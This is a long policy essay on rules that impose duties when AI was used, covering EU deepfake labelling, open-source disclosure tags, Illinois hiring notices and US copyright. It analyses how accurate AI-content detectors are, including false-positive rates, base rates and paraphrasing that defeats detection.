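# Designing AI Rules That Depend on Facts Regulators Cannot Reliably Observe

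## Rules that apply only if AI was used

Some laws and private rulebooks impose a duty only when artificial intelligence (AI) helped produce something. In the European Union, an advertising agency that publishes a realistic fake video of a real person must label it if an AI system generated or altered it. That duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Programmers who offer code to the main repository of the programming language Rust must disclose whatever a large language model (LLM) wrote. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) announced this requirement in August 2026. Employers in Illinois must notify job applicants when they use AI tools in hiring, under a law that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment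 Decisions* (2026).

The triggering fact of such a duty is the fact that makes it apply, in this case that AI produced or shaped the video, the code or the decision. Rules usually have other conditions too. The EU's labelling duty covers only material that would falsely appear authentic, and only people acting professionally. An official can judge whether a video looks authentic by watching it, and can look up whether its publisher is a business. But AI origin concerns how someone made the video, which watching it may not reveal. A studio could shoot the same scenes with a lookalike and conventional effects, and its film might look identical to the AI version but would not need a label under this rule.

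An authority that cannot tell a film made with AI from one made without it has two poor options. If it acts only when people admit to using AI, the duty burdens only honest people. If it acts on suspicion, it will punish some people who never used AI. Much of the debate over how to design these rules is about how to avoid this choice, or at least make it less harmful.

### Who knows, and who can prove it

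Economists who study contracts distinguish between observable facts, which a party can see, and verifiable facts, which somebody can prove to an authority or a court. Verifiability is the harder standard to meet. A restaurant and its supplier may both know that the fish was stale, but if neither can prove it to a judge, a contract clause about freshness has little effect.

Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, ran into this problem in 2026. They had asked contributors to put an "Assisted-by" tag on code that an LLM helped to write. In *Re*, a July email to the kernel's mailing list, Stoakes (2026) quotes the developer Vlastimil Babka as saying that when an untagged submission looked machine-written, the contributor could deny it, and there was "no definite proof". For the same reason, Babka would say only that such denials had "likely" happened.

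In the three opening examples the parties know the following. For a software project, the "regulator" is whoever enforces the project's policy.

| | Realistic fake video | Code offered to a project | Algorithm that screens job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of the AI | Knows how it made the video | Knows what the model wrote | Knows that it uses the tool, less surely how far a score swayed the recruiter |
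| AI provider | Can log that its system made the video, but may not know who published it | Can log the code, but may not know whether anyone submitted it | Can log the score, but may not know what the recruiter did with it |
| Audience | Viewers see the video | Reviewers see the code and its description | The applicant sees the outcome |
| Regulator | Sees the video and can question the publisher | Sees what reviewers see and can question the contributor | Can investigate an employer, once it has a reason to |

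Only the user always knows directly whether AI was used, and in these examples the user also owes the duty. The provider (the company that supplies the AI system) may also have a record of the use, but not if the user runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

A regulator often starts with no more information about AI use than the audience has. The New York State Comptroller's audit of New York City's hiring-algorithm law found that the city agency had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers did not disclose their AI use, according to a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Job applicants often did not know that an algorithm had screened them, which made them unlikely to complain.

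### Hidden facts, noisy evidence, indefinite facts

Someone who knows that AI was used may have reason to hide it. For commercial art, The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* summarises an argument by the law professor Jacob Noti-Victor, who cites evidence that consumers are less likely to buy a work when they believe AI produced it. US copyright law also does not protect a work whose creator is not human, so a producer who discloses AI use can lose both sales and legal protection. In the kernel, disclosure meant lower priority or a warier review, and Babka concluded that people would "obviously" not disclose.

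The kernel's numbers are consistent with that, though they do not prove it. *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (Linuxiac, 2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 changes in the run-up to Linux 7.3 carried the tag, and that actual AI use is probably much wider. Some contributors left the tag out deliberately, but many had never heard of the requirement. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the maintainers decided in October to drop the tag, and the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer requires it. According to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), the maintainers still want contributors to explain in the covering message how they made a patch (a proposed change to the code).

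Others think a duty is worth having even if people can evade it. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, replied to Babka that concealment also has a downside for contributors, because maintainers stop trusting someone who deceives them and hold that person's later work to a higher standard. Nelson concedes that parts of Rust's policy are unenforceable but defends them, arguing that a clear rule lets moderators identify a violation from what someone did and consider intent only when deciding how to respond. Both arguments depend on violations being discovered at least sometimes. They are most persuasive in a community whose members deal with each other for years, and much less persuasive when a stranger submits one patch and disappears.

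A separate difficulty is that tests of AI origin make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. A careful programmer and a language model can write the same ten lines of code. According to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, a maintainer reading a proposed change cannot tell which of the two produced it. Nelson tells Rust's reviewers, "Style is not evidence". A machine-readable mark from the provider would be better evidence than style, but the European Commission excludes source code from the EU's marking duty.

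The fact may also be indefinite, because AI use comes in degrees and the rule does not settle where it begins. In *Re*, a message in the same kernel debate, Burkov (2026) set out seven levels of help, ranging from an LLM writing a whole patch in a single attempt to a programmer learning something from the AI overview above Google results. Burkov used the tag when an LLM had written the patch, but not when it had only helped to explore designs, find a fault or review finished work, because Burkov thought tagging those cases would cover practically every patch and make the label meaningless. Burkov was unsure whether this reading was right and offered to change. So even a contributor who kept perfect records and wanted to comply could not tell whether the duty applied.

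Clearer drafting might have helped Burkov, but better detection would not have. Rule-makers have set quite different thresholds for disclosure. *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025), which governs the Fedora version of Linux, requires disclosure when a "significant part" of a contribution comes unchanged from a tool. The Illinois draft of December 2025 reached much further. According to Workplace Privacy Report's *Illinois Draft AI Notice Regulations* (2025), it would require notice whenever an employer uses AI to "influence or facilitate" a covered employment decision.

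Regulators need to know which of these problems they face, because a remedy for one can be useless against another. A larger fine may persuade someone to reveal a hidden fact, but it does not make a test more accurate. Where the definition is vague, a larger fine mostly frightens people who are trying to comply.

### Detection rate, false-positive rate and base rate

Three numbers describe what happens when an authority relies on a noisy test. The detection rate is the share of AI-made items that the test flags as AI-made. The false-positive rate is the share of human-made items that the test wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all examined items that are AI-made, and it does not depend on the test.

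Suppose an examiner tests 100 essays, and AI wrote 10 of them (a base rate of 10%). The test has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so it flags 8 of the 10 AI-written essays and 9 of the 90 that people wrote. More than half of the 17 flagged essays are therefore the work of students who did nothing wrong. If AI had written 50 of the essays, the same test would have flagged 40 of those and 5 of the human-written ones, and almost nine in ten flags would have been correct.

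An accused student needs to know how likely a flag is to be right, which can't be calculated from the test's error rates without the base rate, the share of all work that involved AI. Authorities seldom know the base rate, for much the same reasons that they wanted a test. The kernel's maintainers, for example, could count tags but not the patches that an LLM had written.

### Why lawmakers choose this trigger

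Given these difficulties, lawmakers need good reasons to attach duties to AI use at all, and the one they give most readily is deception. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 133*, part of the reasoning that accompanies the AI Act, refers to synthetic content that people find increasingly hard to distinguish from authentic content, and lists manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception among the risks. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, describes the core idea as a right to know when a machine made content that could pass for real. Noti-Victor would extend the point to art that depicts nothing false. Many buyers prefer human work on ethical or aesthetic grounds, and in Noti-Victor's view a seller who does not disclose AI use deceives them even when nobody could tell the difference by looking.

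Disclosure can also help hold people accountable. *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures* (Villegas Bravo, 2024), written for the privacy group EPIC, argues that disclosure creates evidence. Someone defamed by a fake video can use it to prove to a judge that the video is synthetic, and a copyright holder can use it to trace who made an infringing work. This argument is limited because the people most likely to end up in court are also the least likely to have disclosed that they used AI.

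Volume also matters. Recital 133 mentions the "large quantities" of content that AI systems can generate, and Nelson describes the effect on a small institution, the Rust project. When its policy came out, Rust had 1,281 open proposals for code changes and more people willing to write code than to review it. Reviewers used to take a polished proposal as a sign that its author had put in effort and understood the work, and they used that sign to decide how much attention to give it. LLMs removed that signal, and the disclosure duty is partly an attempt to replace it.

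In hiring, the concern is whether people can contest a decision. An applicant who does not know that an algorithm was involved cannot ask what data it used or whether it discriminated. Bloomberg Government reports that rules Illinois proposed in May 2026 would require employers to state how they use the technology and what kinds of data enter the decision. The underlying statute also requires employers to ensure their AI systems do not discriminate against protected groups, according to the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026), and a notice gives applicants a reason to check whether employers comply.

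Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, rejects rules against particular tools. Linuxiac reports that he said developers should understand their code whatever they wrote it with, and sarcastically asked whether the project should ban compilers too. For code this is a serious objection, because a reviewer who cares about quality or workload could set rules about those directly. It has less force against Noti-Victor's argument, because a buyer who wants a picture made by a human cares about its origin, which inspecting its quality won't reveal.

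### Speed limits and cash income

Rules that depend on hard-to-establish facts are much older than AI. A car's speed is one of the easier facts to establish. A radar device measures it from the roadside without the driver's cooperation, and police can present the reading in court along with proof that the device works. The speed limit is exact, and the device's error is small enough that police can allow for it by ignoring drivers who are barely over.

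Tax on cash income is much harder to enforce. A plumber paid in cash knows his total income, but each customer knows only one payment and has no reason to report it, and the tax office sees none of the payments. Tax audits have long shown that people under-report cash income far more than wages, which employers report separately. To depend less on seeing the income itself, tax authorities require businesses to keep records, compare what people declare with what they bank and spend, and oblige third parties such as employers and banks to report payments.

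AI use is more like the plumber's cash than the speed of a car, because the person who owes the duty is usually the one who holds the information. It is harder to measure than cash, since a payment is a definite sum and AI assistance may be a matter of degree. But it could be easier to verify, because much AI output passes through a provider's computers, and regulators could require the provider to supply an independent record, as employers do for wages.

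### Families of design

Rule-makers can require AI providers to build marks into outputs, such as hidden statistical patterns or cryptographically signed records of origin, so that evidence exists before a dispute begins. They can raise fines, hoping to make up for a small chance of detection. They can adopt a presumption that lets an authority treat AI use as established once it proves some other fact, unless the accused party rebuts it. Disclosure mandates require users to tell an audience or an authority that they used AI. Self-certification requires them to sign a statement about their AI use or their compliance, with liability if it is false. Lawmakers can also leave AI out of the rule and regulate deceptive videos, bad patches or discriminatory hiring decisions regardless of how they were made.

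## When people and AI share the work

The kernel developer Burkov was unsure which uses of AI to tag, and the same doubt arises with prose. Suppose a writer plans an essay, a chatbot drafts two sections, the writer rewrites one of them, and a grammar tool goes over the whole essay. Even a perfect detector could not determine whether the essay is "AI-generated", because that depends on how the rule defines the term.

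The same issue arises with images, since photo software fills in missing pixels. Lawmakers have to draw a line somewhere along this range, and the EU and the US Copyright Office have drawn it in different places, largely because their rules have different purposes.

### "Generated or manipulated" in the EU

Two duties in Article 50 of the AI Act depend on whether content came from AI. Providers must put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text, so that software can identify the content as artificially "generated or manipulated". Deployers (those who use AI professionally) must visibly label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, after a grace period described by the European Commission.

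Taken literally, "manipulated" would cover a spellchecker's corrections. The Act therefore exempts AI systems from the marking duty when they perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the user's input. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Editing is no longer standard once it materially changes the content in ways that affect "its meaning, style or intent". The Commission also counts mixed human and AI work as synthetic, so adding human material does not remove the marking duty.

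The European Commission approved the draft text of its transparency guidelines on 20 July 2026. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The Commission's page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and a court could interpret it differently.

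The Commission has already changed its position once on which AI outputs providers must mark. Under its May draft, as the law firm Covington summarised it, providers had to mark AI translations and black-and-white photographs that AI had converted to colour. The July text lists both as standard editing.

### Human authorship in the United States

The Copyright Office focuses on what the human contributed. In a January 2025 report, it states that copyright "requires human authorship", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Copyrightability of Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material*. Since March 2023, applicants have had to disclose AI-generated material and exclude from their claim any that is more than trivial (*de minimis*), according to Crowell & Moring's *New Copyright Office Guidelines for Works Generated by Artificial Intelligence*.

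In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, staff explained that applicants should find that boundary by asking whether the AI material "standing on its own" would be creative enough for copyright. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) cites AI special effects that would count as an independently copyrightable part of a film. The disclosure can be brief, and staff promised that the Office would never demand a "detailed spreadsheet" of every use of AI.

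The U.S. Copyright Office can judge the parts of a work separately instead of classifying the whole. Its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) describes a graphic novel that combined a person's text with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The Office accepted the book as a copyrightable work but refused protection for the individual pictures.

Human and AI contributions are harder to separate when they are blended in one work. The artist Jason Allen applied to register a picture made with Midjourney and would not exclude the machine-made elements. The Copyright Office refused registration because it considered those elements inseparable from the rest, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough* reports that the Office has since argued that Allen could have registered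 the later edits alone.

Allen's lawsuit, which may clarify how far prompting can make someone an author, was still pending in May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). In March the Supreme Court declined to hear another case, on whether AI alone can create a copyrighted work, but Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question later. For now the Copyright Office's test stands, and applicants are using it. Schliep's *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (2026) reports that by April the Office had registered more than 6,000 works that include AI material.

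### Five hard examples

The EU answers below use the Commission's examples where they exist. The copyright answers apply the Office's stand-alone test and are not rulings.

| | EU: must the provider mark it? | EU: must a professional user label it? | US: must a copyright applicant disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proofreads a human essay | No, if the changes are minor | Unclear, if nobody reviews the result | No |
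| AI translates a human article | No | Apparently yes, if it concerns a matter of public interest and nobody reviews it | Probably yes |
| A person rewrites an AI draft | Yes, when the model produces the draft | Usually no, if the rewriting amounts to editorial review | Only for substantial AI passages that survive |
| A programmer accepts autocompleted code | No | No | Depends on how much |
| AI removes a photograph's background | Usually no | Usually no, but possibly in journalism | No |

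The rules conflict most over translation, even within Article 50. The Commission exempts AI translations from marking, but it also gives a reviewed AI-supported translation as an example of the separate labelling exemption for human-reviewed text. This implies that an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest needs a visible label, even though the provider never had to mark it. American law treats a translation as a separate work, which a human translator can normally copyright. An AI translation would therefore probably pass the stand-alone test, and the applicant would have to exclude it from the copyright claim while keeping the rights in the original.

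The Commission's definition of proofreading excludes material changes to meaning, style *or* intent, but its example of text that needs a mark is a rewrite that changes style, structure *and* meaning. Someone writing in a second language might use an AI tool to make an essay fluent without altering any of its points. The change of style arguably takes the edit outside the definition, but the essay does not match the example. Careful officials could therefore disagree about whether it needs a mark, even if they knew exactly what the tool had changed.

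When a person rewrites an AI draft, the provider's duty arises before anyone knows what the writer will do. The writer may later replace every sentence but keep the whole argument. Because copyright protects expression and not ideas, a writer who then applied to register the work would have no AI text to exclude. If some AI text remains, the writer can still claim any sufficiently creative changes or arrangement, according to AUC Woodruff Library's *AI and Copyright in the US* (2026). The Commission's treatment of mixed content suggests that a partly rewritten text would still count as synthetic, although its watermark may by then be too weak to detect.

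The EU's marking duty does not cover code, because code is meant for computers to process. Comments inside the code can also fall outside the duty, but William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, which analyses the draft guidelines, warns that separate documentation is probably covered. Under the copyright test, a closing bracket is trivial, but a long, original function may not be. A program built from a thousand one-line suggestions is harder to classify, because each suggestion would be trivial alone but together they could make up most of the file.

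How the rules treat an edited photograph can depend on context. The Commission lists deleting a background as standard editing, but requires a mark when removing a person or object changes the picture's meaning. These categories can overlap, because a background may contain people. For the labelling duty, the Commission accepts an AI-generated setting behind a real car in an advertisement, provided that the advertisement does not mislead buyers about the car. It warns that substantial editing of the background in a news photograph may affect whether viewers can trust the photograph. The software company performs the same operation in both cases and may not know where the picture will appear.

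### Wording and intellectual contribution

These disputes are about where the line falls. A more basic objection is that AI wording may be the wrong thing to look for. Earp (2026), in *Watermarks are not the solution*, summarises an argument about academic publishing made with the ethicists Julian Savulescu, Udo Schüklenk and Sebastian Porsdam Mann. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Much of the effort to detect AI text comes from a concern with substantive human intellectual contribution, which bears on authorship, credit, originality and responsibility.
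2. A positive test for a watermark, the hidden pattern that some providers build into generated text, shows at most that a model influenced some of the wording.
3. That influence does not reveal whether the model drafted the passage or edited a person's draft, or where the ideas, arguments and evidence came from.
4. So even perfect detection of AI-influenced text may say little about how much a human contributed, or how substantial the contribution was.

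The second and third steps are hard to dispute. The reverse case supports them, since someone could take an entire argument from a chatbot, write it up by hand and leave no AI wording. The final step is less secure. The earlier steps show that a paper's wording can be a poor guide to what the person contributed, but not how often it is. If most heavily AI-written papers sent to a journal came from people who had done little research, AI wording would be a useful warning sign despite the exceptions. Only data on real submissions could settle that. The four ethicists claim only that the correlation "may" be poor, and they accept that evidence of a model's involvement can help investigators looking into undisclosed use.

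A defender of Article 50 could instead reply that some rules are about origin and were never meant to measure credit. The European Commission states that marking concerns how content came about, not who created it. If a campaign worker writes every word of a speech and has an AI system deliver it in an opponent's voice, the intellectual contribution is entirely human, but listeners are still deceived about who spoke. Similarly, the art buyers Noti-Victor describes want to know whether a person made the picture, however clever the prompts were.

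This reply works well for cloned voices and fake videos. It works less well for ordinary prose, because a reader of a polished essay is seldom misled about any event. People may also use a mark for purposes lawmakers did not intend. Mike Masnick uses AI to review and edit articles but not to write them. In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), he argues that a watermark reduces all these uses of AI to a single yes-or-no question, and he expects people hostile to AI to use the answer as an accusation. A teacher or editor who does so is judging credit with a tool designed to show origin, so the ethicists' objection applies in full.

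### What an error rate measures

The definition also determines how accurate a detector is. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 essays, people wrote 700 without AI, wrote another 200 and then had AI polish them, and had AI draft the last 100. A detector flags 7 of the unaided essays, 80 of the polished ones and 90 of the AI drafts, or 177 in all. Its results under two possible rules are as follows.

| | Any AI use counts | Only AI drafting counts |
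|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% (300 of 1,000) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |
| Detection rate | 57% (170 of 300) | 90% (90 of 100) |
| False-positive rate | 1% (7 of 700) | 10% (87 of 900) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 96% (170 of 177) | 51% (90 of 177) |

The detector flags the same essays in both columns, but the 80 polished essays it flags are correct detections under one rule and false accusations under the other. Even a detector that measured AI influence on wording perfectly would face this problem, because it would flag all 200 polished essays and somebody would still have to decide whether to count them as violations.

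A company could leave the polished essays out of its test and report a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a combination that neither rule produces on the full set. Earp mentions that the detection service Pangram reports near-perfect accuracy. Before relying on such a figure, a regulator would need to know whether the test included mixed texts and how the testers classified them. That classification can also go out of date. A detector that flagged AI translations would have been correct under the Commission's May draft, but the same flags would be false positives under its July text, at least for the marking duty.

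### Thresholds, scales and lists

Most rule-makers use a single threshold, since a duty either applies or does not. Setting it at any AI use makes the rule easy to state but covers nearly everyone, which was Burkov's worry about the kernel's tag. Higher thresholds, such as Fedora's "significant part" or the Copyright Office's "more than *de minimis*", exclude trivial help but leave people near the line unsure whether the duty applies to them. Because a small difference in conduct triggers the whole duty, users also have a reason to describe their use as just below the line.

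A graded scale gives an audience more information than a yes-or-no label. Masnick points to the REAL Rating, which places AI use on a scale from one to five. Such a scale has four boundaries to dispute instead of one, though a mistake matters less if neighbouring grades have similar consequences. Enforcement is a larger problem, because a watermark test that cannot distinguish drafting from editing cannot confirm that an essay is a three rather than a four. Scales therefore suit voluntary statements to readers better than duties backed by fines.

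Rule-makers can also list particular uses, as the Commission does. Its examples exempt spellchecking but not AI summaries, so users need not work out what "substantially" means in those cases. Lists still leave some uncertainty, because entries such as "minor cropping" are themselves vague and officials must revise the lists as tools and opinions change. The Commission also provides a general test for anything its list omits, and this combination is probably the most helpful for someone who wants to comply. It helps an authority much less when someone denies using AI, because proving from the finished text that a machine translated it may be no easier than proving that a machine substantially altered it.

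## How often detectors get it wrong

When someone denies using AI and the provider has left no mark or record, an authority has little to examine except the item itself. A forensic detector is software that infers from the words, pixels or code alone whether AI produced them. The best text detectors now make very few mistakes on text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. Detectors do much worse on edited text, on images that circulate online and on code.

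### Scores and thresholds

Text detectors mostly work in one of two ways, one of which is statistical. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. A statistical detector uses its own language model to measure how predictable each word is. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes two refinements of this method. Binoculars combines measurements from two models, and Fast-DetectGPT scores many slightly altered versions of the text to see how the probabilities shift.

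Other detectors are trained classifiers. Their developers collect large numbers of human and AI-written texts, and a neural network learns whatever patterns best separate them. The commercial detector Pangram works this way. Many image detectors also learn from examples, in their case to detect fine traces that generators leave in the pixels.

Both methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags an item. A higher threshold means fewer false positives but more missed cases. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that an authority first set the highest false-positive rate it can tolerate, then compare how much AI text each detector catches at that rate. Many researchers now report results this way, usually at a false-positive rate of 1%.

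Researchers also use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a measure that does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A high AUROC can be misleading for enforcement, because a detector may score most AI texts above most human ones and still catch few AI texts at a threshold strict enough to protect innocent people.

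### Text

In the easiest tests, the leading commercial detectors are close to perfect. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 plainly AI-generated ones. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on 1,992 human passages, from novels to restaurant reviews, and matching passages from four AI models. In every genre, Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages and missed at most 2% of the AI passages from any model. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. These results somewhat favour the detectors, because Jabarian and Imas tuned the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors.

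The research group Epoch AI ran a harder test in mid-2026. It collected 495 passages that 99 authors had published before 2022 and had three AI models write new ones. The models wrote half of the new passages from only a short prompt, such as a request for a story about a lost dog, and the other half from five passages by a real author and an instruction to imitate the style.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
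|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Style imitations missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

A detector that makes no errors on 495 human-written passages may still make errors on others. One that wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on that many, and a university using it to check 10,000 honest essays would accuse about 60 students.

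Turnitin, which many universities use, is harder to assess because the best-known figures come from the company itself. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* quotes a Turnitin white paper that reports a false-positive rate of 0.51% for academic documents. Turnitin has given a rate of 4% for single sentences, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*, which also reports that the company declined to make its service available for testing.

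Detectors have more trouble with mixed authorship. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took reviews of scientific papers written in 2017 or earlier and produced AI versions with varying amounts of human input. Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews, and GPTZero caught 95.8%. Pangram flagged none of the untouched human reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%. But when an AI model had only polished the grammar and flow of a human review, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the results "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%, although both also offer a "mixed" label.

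Some conferences allow this kind of polishing, so under their rules each of those flags would be a false accusation. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, received over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If reviewers had written all of them and then polished them with AI, a 3% error rate would have produced about 2,250 false accusations. Saha and colleagues found similar error rates for AI translation, but not for the lighter corrections typical of Grammarly. Fast-DetectGPT, the best of the free statistical detectors they tried, caught 70% of fully AI-generated reviews and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the polished ones.

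Outside the laboratory, researchers don't know for certain which texts are AI-written, but they can check whether detectors agree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes a sample of 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 118 of them, including 108 that Pangram had labelled AI. At least one of the two detectors was wrong about each of those 118 articles.

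### Images and code

Image detectors have a much weaker record. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten specialised detectors on 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. On average, the detectors caught 27.6% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the photographs, so an AI image was only about 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as a real photograph. One detector had averaged 95% accuracy on eight older benchmarks, weighting real and AI images equally. On the new images it scored 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

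General-purpose AI models did better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. They succeeded partly by using information outside the picture. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, rejected an image of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire. When Yu and colleagues cropped the surrounding social media posts out of 126 images, the share that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught fell from 62% to 34%. Such context helps a fact-checker examining a picture of a famous landmark, but an insurer examining a photograph of somebody's kitchen will have much less of it.

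Small edits are especially hard to catch because almost all the pixels in the picture still come from a real camera. In one case in the collection, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. The collection may understate the problem, since Yu and colleagues could include an image only if somebody had already documented that AI was involved.

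Ordinary handling also destroys evidence, so a person who reposts a picture may make it harder to test without meaning to hide anything. Many websites compress the images that people upload, and *TextRich* (2026) reports that JPEG compression hurt the best detector in its tests more than the other common processing steps did. *DailyBench* (2026) explains that compression suppresses the fine detail many detectors rely on. One newer detector held up better, with accuracies of 74% to 85% on three difficult image generators under heavy compression.

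Detectors have less evidence to use in code than in prose, because programming languages restrict what anyone can write. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 11,773 files that AI had written or changed and 2,541 human files. At a false-positive rate of 1%, six statistical detectors each caught less than 1% of the AI files, the best existing trained detector caught 36.1%, and the researchers' own method caught 48.4%. Their method therefore missed more than half of the AI files at that rate, even though its AUROC of 0.85 sounds respectable.

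Detectors did worst on files in which AI had completed or filled in part of a human's work, which is how many programmers use it. On a separate collection of code that people and AI had written together, the best version of the new method caught 19.1% of the files. In *AICD Bench* (2026), which covers two million code samples and 77 AI models, the best detector scored below random guessing on unfamiliar kinds of code. Nelson's advice to Rust's reviewers that style is not evidence therefore also applies to software that judges style.

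### What a flag is worth

When few of the items checked are AI-made, many of a detector's flags can be wrong, even if it is much more accurate than the one in the earlier 100-essay example. Suppose an authority checks 10,000 items with a detector that catches 90% of AI-made items and wrongly flags 1% of human-made ones.

| | 10% of items are AI-made | 1% of items are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 of 1,000 AI-made items | 90 of 100 AI-made items |
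| Wrong flags | 90 of 9,000 human-made items | 99 of 9,900 human-made items |
| Share of flags that are correct | 91% | 48% |

The share of flags that are correct is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-positive rate and *b* is the base rate of AI use. When AI use is rare, the false-positive rate matters most because it applies to nearly everything the authority checks.

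The gap between text and image detectors greatly changes these counts. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran the text detector Pangram on 5,000 abstracts (summaries of scientific papers) published before ChatGPT existed, and it wrongly flagged one. At that rate, the 99 wrong flags in the right-hand column would fall to two. Even at 0.11%, the top of the researchers' margin of error, there would be only 11. For the average specialised image detector in Yu and colleagues' test, the same column would have about 28 correct flags and 1,150 wrong ones.

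An authority that doesn't know the base rate might estimate it by running the detector on everything, but the estimate will be too high if the detector flags uses that the rule allows. Pangram's developer announced that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another AI conference. Saha and colleagues warn that this figure probably includes reviews that people wrote with only some help from AI.

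### Evasion and new models

Laboratory tests usually involve people who are not trying to avoid detection, but a rule with penalties gives people a reason to try. The best-known method is to have software paraphrase the AI text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate of a trained OpenAI detector from 100% to 60%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The AUROC of statistical detectors fell from 0.97 to 0.25, so they tended to rank AI text as more human than human text. Paraphrasing reduced the quality of the text somewhat, since human raters gave about 70% of the paraphrases high marks for preserving the content.

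Commercial detectors have improved since then, partly because their developers now train them on paraphrased text. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught most AI passages after a commercial "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to sound human, while GPTZero and Originality.ai were more vulnerable. In Saha and colleagues' test, Pangram labelled 92.8% of disguised AI reviews "AI" or "mixed", and GPTZero 86.7%. But a "mixed" label is less useful where the rule permits polishing, and the same disguise also made honest, AI-polished reviews more likely to be labelled "AI".

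The results for scientific abstracts are much less encouraging. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram's high scores for AI-written abstracts largely disappeared after humanizing. Scientific prose was also the hardest genre in Epoch AI's test, where the three detectors missed 24% to 29% of the imitations of scientific prose but only 1% to 5% of the imitations of fiction. Strict conventions may leave scientists fewer ways to sound different from a machine. A journal editor would learn little about this weakness from an overall accuracy figure that includes novels and blogs.

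Detectors can also fail when nobody is trying to evade them, because AI companies release new models. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, reduce abstracts to their key points and rewrite them from those points. They trained their own detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector trained on text from the model it was checking typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models still worked well on most of its new ones, but they caught only 26.6% of rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

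Those two models differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors, and detectors generally transferred less well between models whose word choices differed more. A regulator could treat a large difference in vocabulary as a warning sign, because checking for one requires only a sample of the new model's writing. Updating a detector is not enough by itself, because older models remain in use, and detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

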